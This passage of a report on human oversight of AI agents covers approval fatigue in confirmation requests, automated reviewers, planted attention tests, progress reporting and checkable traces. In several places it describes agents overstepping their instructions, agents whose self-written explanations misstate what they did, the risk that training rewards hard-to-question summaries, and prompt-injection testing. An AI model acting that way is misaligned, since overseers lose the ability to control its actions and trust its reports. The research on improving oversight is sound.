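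Users could set similar standing rules for other kinds of action. Pochampally and colleagues propose settings such as always asking before sending an email and never asking before searching files. They warn that too many settings may lead people to allow everything or block everything. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants blocked less overreach with rules they had written themselves than by approving each action or having a model review it. They set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them while the agent was working.

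## Keeping people attentive to confirmation requests

A confirmation request protects users only if they read it, so approval fatigue can make it useless. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks before running commands or changing files. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), gave the figure as 93% in March.

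A high approval rate does not prove that people aren't reading. If only one request in 100 should be refused, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99%. Anthropic therefore compares the figure with how often users reject the plans Claude Code presents, which is 39% of the time. This suggests that people object when they have something to think about. But users may reject a plan only because they want part of it changed, so the two rates don't measure attention in the same way.

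Users' settings are stronger evidence, because users who exempt actions from confirmation don't review those actions at all. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a request, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62% had either used a mode that skips requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with requests turned off.

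Smaller studies found similar habits. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read such requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the burden of reviewing actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

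Salerno and colleagues suggest that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than growing trust. An agent that asks less often because the user keeps saying yes could therefore be learning from approvals the user gave without thinking.

### The study of 1,053 testers

To measure how often people catch a dangerous confirmation request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment, knowing that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

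The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after seeing 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer, a second AI model that allows or blocks an agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate did not fall in longer sessions.

The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but some of it could also have come from a change in who was being measured. If people who approve quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests, the later group would have contained fewer careful readers. The early figure matters more for a designer. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command before they had seen many requests, so asking less often would not by itself have made most of them careful.

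The automated reviewer missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them. If the two had made unrelated mistakes, the testers would have caught about 16 (13.6% of 116), so the commands the reviewer missed were probably harder for people to judge too. Having both check every command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results when it made automated review the default. The testers had no project of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than a developer working on a company's live database. Knowing that they were being evaluated could also have made them more careful. The 13.6% figure is good evidence that people can miss obvious dangers, but it is a poor estimate of how many a particular team would miss.

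A test that contains only dangerous commands also can't measure how often a reviewer blocks harmless ones, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In March, Anthropic reported that its reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its employees' work. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent took more initiative than the user wanted. Fifty-two cases is a small sample, and the company has changed the reviewer since.

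In Anthropic's other comparison, a model graded the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

Nobody had assigned users to the two modes at random. Anthropic had already advised people to review high-stakes work themselves, so the manual sessions may have involved more systems where serious harm was possible. The percentages also depend on what the safety system flagged. If it flagged 1% of all manual sessions and 3% of all automated ones, flagged serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of manual sessions and 0.072% of automated ones, reversing the comparison. Those flagging rates are invented, but they are compatible with the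 published percentages.

### Habituation before AI agents

People ignored computer warnings long before they began supervising AI agents. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, followed 102 students who installed apps on their own phones over three weeks. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject apps with certain permissions, such as deleting photos, but they did so less and less as the weeks went on.

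Students who saw an average of fewer than five warnings a day still obeyed them less over time, so people can get used to warnings that are not especially frequent. Obedience fell more slowly among students whose warnings kept changing in appearance. According to BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), slight changes in appearance led people to heed warnings 20% more of the time. A new colour or animation can make someone look at an agent's request, but it doesn't help them decide whether the requested command is safe.

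Whether people heed a browser warning depends a lot on the warning itself. In 2013, users of Google's Chrome browser clicked past about 70% of warnings about a website's security certificate, but only about 23% of malware warnings. After Google redesigned the certificate warning to steer people towards the safe choice, the share who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. An agent can't steer users towards refusal in every request, because they should approve most of them.

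Clinicians have a similar problem with alerts from medical software. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite research on this "alert fatigue" to argue for tracking whether reviewers disagree with an agent less often as they tire. The comparison is imperfect because medical software usually alerts a clinician when it has detected a possible problem, while a coding agent may ask about every command it runs.

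### What helps people catch more

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports much better results than Anthropic did. Its participants, who did not work in the software industry, supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. They had frequent reasons to say no, and the requests described each action in plain language. Eighteen requests may also be too few to tire anyone.

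Another group saw only ten requests, because a model had already approved eight of the actions the task required. This group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions. The difference between the groups could easily be chance, but there was no sign that fewer requests made people stricter. People in this group spent longer on each request, about 12 seconds on average compared with 8, perhaps because the model had dealt with the easy cases.

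Some approvals in Yan's experiment were probably deliberate. Of the 34 people who reviewed every action, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Approving an unrequested action is not always a lapse of attention, since the person may have read the request and thought the action useful.

The content of confirmation requests can matter more than their number. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies individual invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, so the user can spot the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

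Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers into four groups and gave each group a different kind of confirmation request. Every participant judged six safe and six unsafe actions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
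| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. In the auditor example, the last version states that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor, and it links to the steps that show this. The further benefit of organising the facts is uncertain, because the adjusted estimate ranged from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more.

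Better requests took about twice as long to answer as short ones, and participants found them more demanding. That may be acceptable twice a day but not 50 times a day. The volunteers were unpaid, the researchers describe their analysis as exploratory, and half of the actions were unsafe, a far higher share than a real user would see. People who expect trouble in every second request will probably read more carefully than people who expect it once a year.

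*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in products show only a raw command on a single line.

### Handing the review to a second model

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue by making most approval requests unnecessary. In its auto mode, an automated reviewer checks actions that could do damage and lets the others go ahead. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After repeated blocks, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

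On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. The company's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the built-in starting mode for Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. OpenAI's Codex has a similar option called Auto-review.

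Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, says that automated review lets Claude work nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. The customers she interviewed still make exceptions. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health has set the automated reviewer not to approve messages to other people. The students in Pochampally's experiment similarly objected when an agent emailed a professor without showing them the message.

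Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although people in its tester study were much worse at reviewing than the model. The advice makes more sense if the person expects a dangerous step and knows the system well, unlike the testers, who were interrupted in the middle of routine work. It also doesn't require turning off the automated reviewer, since a person can check the few critical steps while the model checks the rest.

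The programmer Simon Willison (2026), on his weblog the day after Anthropic's announcement, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He was more worried about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in material it reads, such as a web page. A company commissioned by Anthropic made 720 such attacks on Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Willison wanted more independent confirmation of results like these.

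He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This protection doesn't depend on a person or model noticing a bad action, but it limits what the agent can do. An agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it, but it can't repair it either. Anthropic also notes that keeping an agent isolated takes work, because each new ability needs its own configuration.

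### Losing the ability to supervise

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi raise a different objection to both manual and automated review. They argue that supervising an agent erodes the skills needed to supervise it. A user who mostly approves actions looks for evidence and works through problems less often, gradually knows less about the work, and is poorly prepared to step in when something unusual happens. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation.

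Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. Developers often use approvals as a sign that an agent is doing well. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are harder to question. They have not measured whether this happens. Much of the research they cite concerns other forms of automation or AI tools that only produce text, so it doesn't show how quickly people who supervise agents lose their skills.

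They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions, often in the middle of a long plan. That seems to describe the task correctly, but people may still learn which requests deserve attention if they find out what happened after a bad approval.

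When a model reviews requests automatically, the ones it passes on may reach someone who has not followed the work for hours, so they have to explain more than requests in a session the user is watching. Mitchell and her co-authors suggest slowing the user down at important moments, for example by asking what assumption the approval rests on or having the user record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. They also suggest breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks, and regular practice at doing the work without AI. They acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike designs that make them rely on AI less.

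### Many quick requests or a few slow ones

An example with invented numbers shows when it is better to ask less often. Suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous actions over 1,000 sessions. Under Policy A, it asks the user for confirmation 20 times per session, and these requests cover all ten dangerous actions. The user spends 5 seconds on each request and catches 10% of the dangerous actions. Under Policy B, the agent asks only twice per session, using criteria such as whether the action can be undone. These requests cover eight of the ten dangerous actions, and the user spends 15 seconds on each request and catches 40% of those eight.

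The number caught is

dangerous actions × share covered by a request × share the user catches when asked.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in 1,000 sessions | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| User's time | 27.8 hours | 8.3 hours |
| Dangerous actions covered | 10 | 8 |
| Dangerous actions caught | 1 | 3.2 |
| User's time per dangerous action caught | 27.8 hours | 2.6 hours |

Policy B never asks about two of the dangerous actions, but it still catches about three times as many as Policy A in less than a third of the time. At a catch rate of 40%, though, it catches more than Policy A only if its requests cover more than 25% of the dangerous actions (0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1).

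The 40% is also an assumption. In Hossain's experiment, people who saw only a short description refused 45% of unsafe actions and took about 16 seconds over each decision. But half of the actions they judged were unsafe, while under Policy B only one request in 250 would be. Anthropic's testers, who saw a single dangerous command among many harmless ones, caught it about 17% of the time, even early in a session. The next table shows how many dangerous actions Policy B would catch at each of these rates.

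| Dangers covered by a request | User catches 40% | User catches 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.2 |

At 17%, Policy B has to cover about 59% of the dangerous actions to catch as many as Policy A. It would still save the user more than 19 hours, so a designer might accept slightly lower coverage, but not if the uncovered actions are the worst ones. If one of the two actions that Policy B never asks about would delete a company's customer records, catching two extra mistakes elsewhere would not make up for it. Counting dangerous actions gives them all equal weight, so the designer should also compare the losses.

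An automated reviewer could raise the total under either policy. If it stopped 89% of dangerous actions, as in the tester study, it would catch 8.9 of the ten before the user saw any request. Confirmation requests would then matter mainly for the remaining one or so, which may be harder to spot than average. Policy B's 40% would probably be too high for those.

The comparison leaves out safe actions that the user refuses by mistake. In Hossain's experiment, people refused between 8% and 14% of safe actions. Even if a real user refused only 1%, Policy A would produce about 200 needless refusals in 1,000 sessions and Policy B about 20. Each refusal could lead the agent to do the job in a worse way.

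### Measuring attention with planted requests

A designer can measure the catch rate, rather than assume it, by planting test requests. The system occasionally shows a request for a dangerous action that the agent hasn't proposed, and records whether the user refuses it. Approving the request must not run anything, as in Anthropic's study. The system should tell the user immediately afterwards that it was a test, so that nobody wastes time looking for damage.

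The catch rate is the share of planted requests that users refuse. Under Policy B, planting one request in every ten sessions would add 100 requests and take about 25 minutes in total. If users refused 40 of them, the true rate would probably be between 30% and 50%. With only 20 planted requests and eight refusals, it could be from about 19% to 61%, a range too wide for comparing two designs. A designer with few sessions could combine results from several users, though an average may hide one person who approves everything.

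The tests have to resemble the dangers the agent might produce. If its usual mistake is a payment to a slightly wrong account, a test with an obviously destructive command will overstate how often people catch its mistakes. Tests should also come at different points in a session, because Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangers after many requests.

Planting test requests also changes the behavior being measured. With 100 tests added to Policy B, about one request in 19 would look dangerous instead of one in 250. Users who know this may read more carefully, which is useful, but the measured rate would then apply only while the tests continue.

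Planted requests always reach the user, so they can't measure coverage, the share of dangerous actions that trigger a request. To measure it, the designer can run actions known to be dangerous through the agent's rules in a test environment and count how many trigger a request. This test includes only the kinds of danger someone thought of, but checking a random sample of the actions that went ahead without a request can reveal others.

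Response times are easier to collect than test results. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for response times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. But time is only a rough sign of attention. In Hossain's experiment, people who read a log of earlier steps took longer than those who saw the same facts organised around the action's consequence, yet they approved more of the unsafe actions.

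Mitchell and her co-authors suggest that an employer could respond to missed tests with a break, a change of task or more training. They warn that records of the test results are a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge performance. Reviewers who fear a bad score may refuse anything that looks like a test, including legitimate requests. To detect this, the designer should record how many safe requests reviewers refuse as well as how many planted ones they catch.

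## Reporting progress during long tasks

An agent works through most of a long task without asking the user for anything, and the user has to decide whether to watch it, step in or do something else. A progress report can help by showing whether the agent is still running, is on course and needs anything from the user.

*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) reviews eleven agents that operate software through the screen, as a person would. It advises designers to plan both for users who watch the agent and for those who leave it running in the background. Someone who is watching can get all three answers from the display, but someone who has left needs a message when the agent can't continue without them.

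| The user's question | The least that answers it | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Is it still running? | The current step and the time of the last change | A spinner, which may keep turning after the agent has frozen |
| Is it on course? | What it is working on, and any choice it made that the user didn't specify | A count of actions |
| Does it need me? | What the user has to do, and what happens if they don't | The word "waiting" in a window the user isn't looking at |

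### Frozen agents and crowded logs

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people try two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Most participants used chatbots often, but none had used an agent before. Each attempted two tasks, such as planning a holiday or making slides.

Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator usually froze without an error message, and many participants did not notice anything had gone wrong. "I didn't realize it was failing," one said. Those who did notice often blamed the website, their own security settings or themselves.

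Other participants complained of too much information. Some wanted only the finished result, while others wanted regular updates so they could supervise. Both groups found the logs hard to read because important milestones looked the same as everything around them. Sending fewer updates would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

Participants also misunderstood requests for help. Operator asked people to take over the browser to sign in to Google Slides, and some thought it was asking them to make the slides. One complained, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me". A clearer request would have been "Sign in to Google Slides, and then I'll make the slides."

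Both products have changed since the study, so the number of errors is weak evidence about current agents. The participants' reactions are more likely to still apply. Participants gave the agents average usability scores of about 70 to 91 out of 100, depending on the task, so a designer who looked only at satisfaction could have missed how often people failed to notice a stalled agent.

Even people who know that an agent has failed can take a long time to find out why. In *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026), six people each examined recordings of three web tasks that an agent had failed to complete. Each person took about 15 minutes in total to find the faults, then about as long again to write guidance for the agent. Many of the faults were small, such as a filter the agent had not applied. The participants could pause and replay the recordings, which someone watching a live agent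 usually can't do.

### Too long to watch, too short to leave

Many agents take a minute or two to respond, which is long enough to be boring but too short to start much else. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) call these pauses micro-waits in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*. They interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily. Ten often watched the agent for mistakes, and one had caught it looking in the wrong folder, but watching felt like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work, and seven looked at their phones or social media. People who left had to keep checking whether the agent had finished, stalled or asked for something, so they could not concentrate on the other task.

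The researchers then built Sidecar, a second chat beside the agent's own. It can read the agent's work but can't change it. Two short lists appear below the chat. One lists decisions the agent has made that the user did not specify, and the other lists ideas the user might want to explore. Clicking a decision shows the evidence for it, such as the relevant code.

Sixteen people tested Sidecar, each doing one task with it and one without. Half of them made short promotional videos and half built small web tools. The researchers recorded 119 waits, and the median wait was just over a minute both with and without Sidecar.

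| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Median rating of how fragmented their attention felt (out of 7) | 6 | 3 |
| Median rating of progress made while waiting (out of 7) | 2 | 5 |
| Median rating of mental demand (out of 7) | 2.5 | 5 |

Staying on the agent's tab is not necessarily better, since one person without Sidecar spent a wait answering their manager's questions. But ten of the 16 were not quite happy with how they had used their waits without Sidecar. The higher mental demand is a serious drawback for anyone who delegated the task so they could think about something else.

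The list of decisions is the part most relevant to progress reports. Six participants noticed an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. One participant, who was building a game, realised while waiting that they wanted a different game and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same person understood what the agent was making only when the interface appeared.

Decisions were useful only at a level the user cared about. A designer with no coding background saw questions about an algorithm, which she was happy to leave to the agent. She wanted to know where it had got the spacing and the font. Ideas about later stages of the work were also tiring, and one participant said thinking a single step ahead was comfortable. Pu and colleagues recommend letting users choose what kind of suggestions they see and how often, and keeping suggestions easy to ignore. They dropped an early version that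 showed whole cards appearing and disappearing because it drew too much attention.

They also tried having a model predict how long each wait would last, but its predictions were not accurate enough and tended to be too long. Sidecar measures elapsed time instead. A designer with the same problem could show when the agent started and what it has finished, rather than a countdown that may be wrong.

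The study's comparison condition offered no support, so its results can't separate the effect of the decision list from that of the chat. The researchers measured attention and experience, not the quality of the finished work. The tasks were not the participants' own, and five people mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest.

### Opening up the details

Progressive disclosure is a way to serve users who want different amounts of information. The display starts with a short summary, and the user can open it to see more. For an agent looking for a conference venue, the layers might be:

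- a status line: "Checking prices, 4 of 12 venues done, last change 20 seconds ago";
- the steps: the venues it has checked, the price of each, and any that it could not check;
- the raw actions: every page it opened, every button it clicked and every error it received.

Shome and colleagues recommend this approach, with milestones visible and routine actions collapsed. It works only if the top layer contains enough for the user to decide whether to open the next one. A dispute over Claude Code in early 2026 shows how hard that is.

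Claude Code runs in a terminal, a text window with little room for layout. By version 2.1.20, released in January 2026, it was combining file reads and searches into collapsed groups. According to Anthropic's release notes, the groups now began with "Reading" during the work and "Read" once it was complete. Users saw a line such as "Read 4 files" where the display had once named each file. On 11 February, WXLCKNO posted *Claude Code Is Being Dumbed Down* on the technology forum Hacker News, where it drew nearly 400 comments.

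Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, said the agent used to run unattended for less than 30 seconds but now often ran for minutes, hours or days. Users had complained that the output was overwhelming. Anthropic's staff had tried the new display for over a month, and he said most users preferred it, but he gave no figures.

The critics mostly wanted the file names back, not the old volume of output, because the names showed whether the agent was looking in the right place. One had often interrupted Claude to add context after seeing them. Another, a chief technology officer, wanted to see what Claude was reading in the first three seconds and then move on to other work. In a large company's code, files with "payment" in their names may belong to unrelated parts of the business, so Claude could be reading the wrong ones. A third asked what anyone was supposed to do with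 the information that Claude had read two files.

A progress update that gives only the number of files shows that the agent is running, but not that it is working in the right place. Listing the file names takes a little more space and shows both. Suppose one run in 20 starts in the wrong place and wastes 10 minutes, and a user who reads the names for three seconds notices the mistake half the time. Reading the names then saves an average of 15 seconds per run (0.05 × 0.5 × 600), five times as long as the reading takes.

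Anthropic kept the short summaries as the default. "Verbose mode" had shown much more detail. Anthropic changed it to show the file paths and moved the agent's reasoning and other output behind a keyboard shortcut. Cherny also promised clearer output from subagents, the helper agents that Claude Code starts for parts of a task. The change to verbose mode technically met the critics' request, but several still rejected it because they remembered the mode showing too much text. Cherny agreed that the team should probably have renamed it. Another user suggested that the display explain for a few days how to get the file names back.

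Some users patched the program themselves. The page for one patch, *show file in collapsed read*, cites 184 reactions to the original complaint on GitHub, where users report problems with the software. Neither this number nor the Hacker News comments show what most users wanted, since satisfied users had little reason to respond.

A similar argument followed over the agent's reasoning. In a later thread, Cherny said the display now hid it "since most people don't look at it". According to Anthropic's documentation, summaries of the reasoning are off by default in interactive sessions, but users can turn them back on. How often people look at something is a weak guide to its value, though. Some critics used the reasoning to catch wrong assumptions, and even if they rarely caught one, each catch could save a lot of work.

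### Forty minutes, three ways

An agent can message a user who has left on a schedule, after each stage, or only when there is a problem. To compare these approaches, suppose a user asks an agent at 10:00 to find venues for a 60-person conference on 14 May and shortlist three. At 10:17, the agent finds that a booking site called VenueList requires a sign-in to show prices for four of the venues. It finishes at 10:40. The user doesn't reply to any message, so the work is the same under all three approaches.

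| Time | Every ten minutes | At each milestone | Only for exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:06 | | "I've found 12 venues that hold 60 people. Next I'll check their prices for 14 May." | |
| 10:10 | "Checking prices: 1 of 12 venues done." | | |
| 10:17 | | | "VenueList needs you to sign in before I can see prices for four of the 12 venues. Sign in here, or I'll leave them out. I'm checking the other eight now." |
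| 10:20 | "Checking prices: 4 of 12 venues done, 4 need a sign-in." | | |
| 10:28 | | "I've checked prices for eight venues. The other four need you to sign in to VenueList." | |
| 10:30 | "Comparing eight venues." | | |
| 10:40 | "Your shortlist is ready. I left out four venues that needed a sign-in." | The same message | The same message |

The scheduled messages show that the agent is running, but a status line could do that without interrupting anyone. The agent reports the sign-in problem three minutes late, in a message that looks much like the routine one before it. A longer interval would increase the delay, which averages half the interval.

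Milestone reports give the user a chance to correct a misunderstanding. If the agent has listed venues that hold 60 people standing, and the user needs seats, the message at 10:06 might reveal the mistake before the agent checks prices. An agent that reports only exceptions would say nothing, because it doesn't know anything is wrong. But milestones are a poor way to report a blockage. Here the user hears about the sign-in 11 minutes late, and an agent that got completely stuck would never reach the next milestone.

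Reporting by exception sends the fewest messages and gets urgent ones to the user at once. But silence can mean either that all is well or that the agent has crashed. When Operator froze, for example, it sent no message. A separate timer can alert the user when the agent hasn't completed a step for, say, five minutes. The timer should track completed steps rather than clicks, because an agent can keep clicking a broken button without making progress.

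*ReUseIt* includes a more precise method, which learns from earlier runs what a web page should look like before and after each important step. If the page looks wrong, the agent retries the step up to three times and then notifies the user. The notice covers where the failure happened, why it counts as one, what the agent did to cause it and how the user could help. The method depends on a model judging screenshots correctly. In a related test, GPT-4o agreed with a person on whether whole tasks had succeeded in 35 of 45 cases. Newer models may do better, but some false alarms and missed failures are likely.

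None of these studies compared the three schedules. For the conference task, a sensible combination would be a status line that anyone can check, a message at 10:06 while the work is still easy to correct, another at 10:17 because the agent needs help, and one at the end. A task that takes a minute needs a message only if the agent gets stuck.

### Supervising several agents

Four participants in Pu's experiment said they ran several agents at once, and one described "skipping between conversations". If a user checks each agent for 15 seconds every five minutes, one agent takes 5% of their time and five take 25%, not counting the effort of remembering what each one is doing.

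Messages also add up when several agents work at once. Five agents doing tasks like the venue search would send 20 messages in 40 minutes if they reported every ten minutes, and 15 if they reported at milestones. If only one of the five ran into a problem, reporting by exception would produce six messages, one about the problem and five announcing finished tasks. Each message also has to name its task, because someone with five tasks open won't know which one "Sign-in needed" refers to.

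A single overview can replace most of the switching between windows. It should list agents that need the user first, then those that have stopped making progress, then those that have finished, and finally those running normally. Sorting by latest activity would push stuck agents down the list, because they produce no new activity. When several agents have questions, the order in which the user answers them also matters.

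The overview doesn't show whether an agent has misunderstood its task, so the user still needs to check each agent early on. The chief technology officer in the Claude Code dispute often started a session and checked which files it read first before turning to another. Starting five agents a minute apart would give the user time to check each one's first steps, rather than having to check all five at once.

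Pu and colleagues suggest that a tool like Sidecar could monitor several agents and show the user which runs most need attention, or encourage the user to concentrate on one or two. They have not tested either idea. Two participants ran the same request in several tabs so they could choose among the results. A stream of decisions from every tab would be especially distracting for them, and a single list of the points where the versions differ might be more useful.

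## Presenting finished work so that it can be checked

When an agent has finished, its user can accept the result, check it or do the task again. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh effort against benefit when they decide how closely to engage with an AI's work. On this account, overreliance, which means accepting an agent's output when it is wrong, can happen because checking seems to take more effort than it is worth, as well as through carelessness. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking easier.

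Suppose a family asks an agent whether annual passes to an aquarium would cost less than day tickets. The agent's answer has a one in ten chance of being wrong, and acting on a wrong answer would waste the equivalent of 40 minutes, so accepting the answer unchecked loses 4 minutes on average. Redoing the research would take 10 minutes and reading everything the agent did would take 8, so the family should accept the answer even though it may be wrong.

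A summary they could check in 2 minutes would change this, but only if it helped them find the errors. The rule for confirmation requests, p × r × L > c, applies here too. Checking the summary would save them 2 minutes on average if they found every error, but no time if they found only half.

### Why explanations can mislead

Much of the earlier research was on systems that made a single recommendation and explained it. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. In other experiments, explanations often did not improve people's decisions. Vasconcelos and her co-authors suggest that this research covered only a narrow range of how much effort it takes to check the AI and how much people gain by checking. If an explanation doesn't make it easier to tell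 whether the AI is right, there is no reason to expect people to rely on the AI more wisely.

These results are a warning for designers of agents, but they aren't conclusive. An agent's work can take much longer to check than a single recommendation, so a good explanation can save more effort. But a language model writes its own explanation, which may not match what it did. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) gives the example of a summary that describes how the agent found a product meeting every condition, although the agent had failed to apply the right filters and missed a better product.

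A longer explanation can make people too confident in an answer. In the experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants judged language models' answers to questions, with explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

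The wording of the explanation also strongly affected people's confidence. They were least confident when it included "I am not sure", and more confident with "I am somewhat sure". A reader can therefore learn something from a few words of doubt that they wouldn't learn from another paragraph of reasons, provided the agent is unsure when it is likely to be wrong.

Some of the answers came from GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, which are long out of date. But the finding about length concerns how people read, which better models don't obviously change. With better models, a confident reader is more likely to be right, which makes the remaining errors easier to miss.

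### What people miss in a trace

A trace is the record of steps, reasons and screenshots that an agent shows its user. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of traces from Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype whose users approve a plan before work starts. Each study had 12 participants, who all worked for a large technology company and already knew about agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent and its user got one of nine completed attempts wrong when adding a pizza to an online basket, and five of ten when listing a website's tuna appetisers. The third task was to work out how much a family of four visiting the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year would save by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 attempts at this task gave the wrong answer.

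In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

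Some of the uncertainty came from the question. The aquarium's prices changed from day to day, and the three participants who realised this differed on whether to use the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. An agent that reports a single figure hides this choice, even if it calculates the figure correctly.

The trace contained many of the missing facts, but participants found it wordy and repetitive, and it was wrong in places. In the failed pizza order, the trace recorded three items going into the basket, and the participant believed it, although the basket held only two. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. The cost-benefit account predicts this behaviour when a doubt is easy to notice but takes effort to settle.

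For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter ways to present a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A citation summary explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The third format listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements the answer had to meet, such as a search for the right day. Participants, eight of whom had also been in the first study, judged two wrong answers and one right answer with each format. They could also open the full trace.

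| Format | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation summary | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

These percentages match 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements about wrong answers, so the best and worst formats differ by only six judgements. Each format had its own three tasks, so some of the difference could come from errors that were easier to spot. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement.

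Participants' reasons help explain the flowchart's poor result. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and one said they could have followed a similar process themselves. But a reasonable series of steps can include a search for the wrong date, and a flowchart shows the steps more clearly than the date. Similarly, in He and colleagues' experiment, the agent had a good plan for a trip to Japan but usually failed to carry it out correctly.

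A list of requirements directs attention to what the answer has to satisfy. One participant ranked it first because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other formats gave an unwarranted impression of confidence. But some people found it confusing to see facts separated from the steps that produced them, and participants went back to the full trace eight times with this format, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation summary.

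The list also took 2.25 minutes longer per answer than the citation summary, and it raised detection by 13 percentage points. If those figures held in practice, the extra time would be worthwhile only when accepting answers unchecked would lose the user more than about 17 minutes per answer on average (2.25 ÷ 0.13). With one answer in ten wrong, each wrong answer would have to lose the user nearly three hours. Real checks would probably be quicker, because the participants were thinking aloud and typing their reasons, but the best format for finding errors may still be too slow for everyday questions.

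### A faster check that found no more errors

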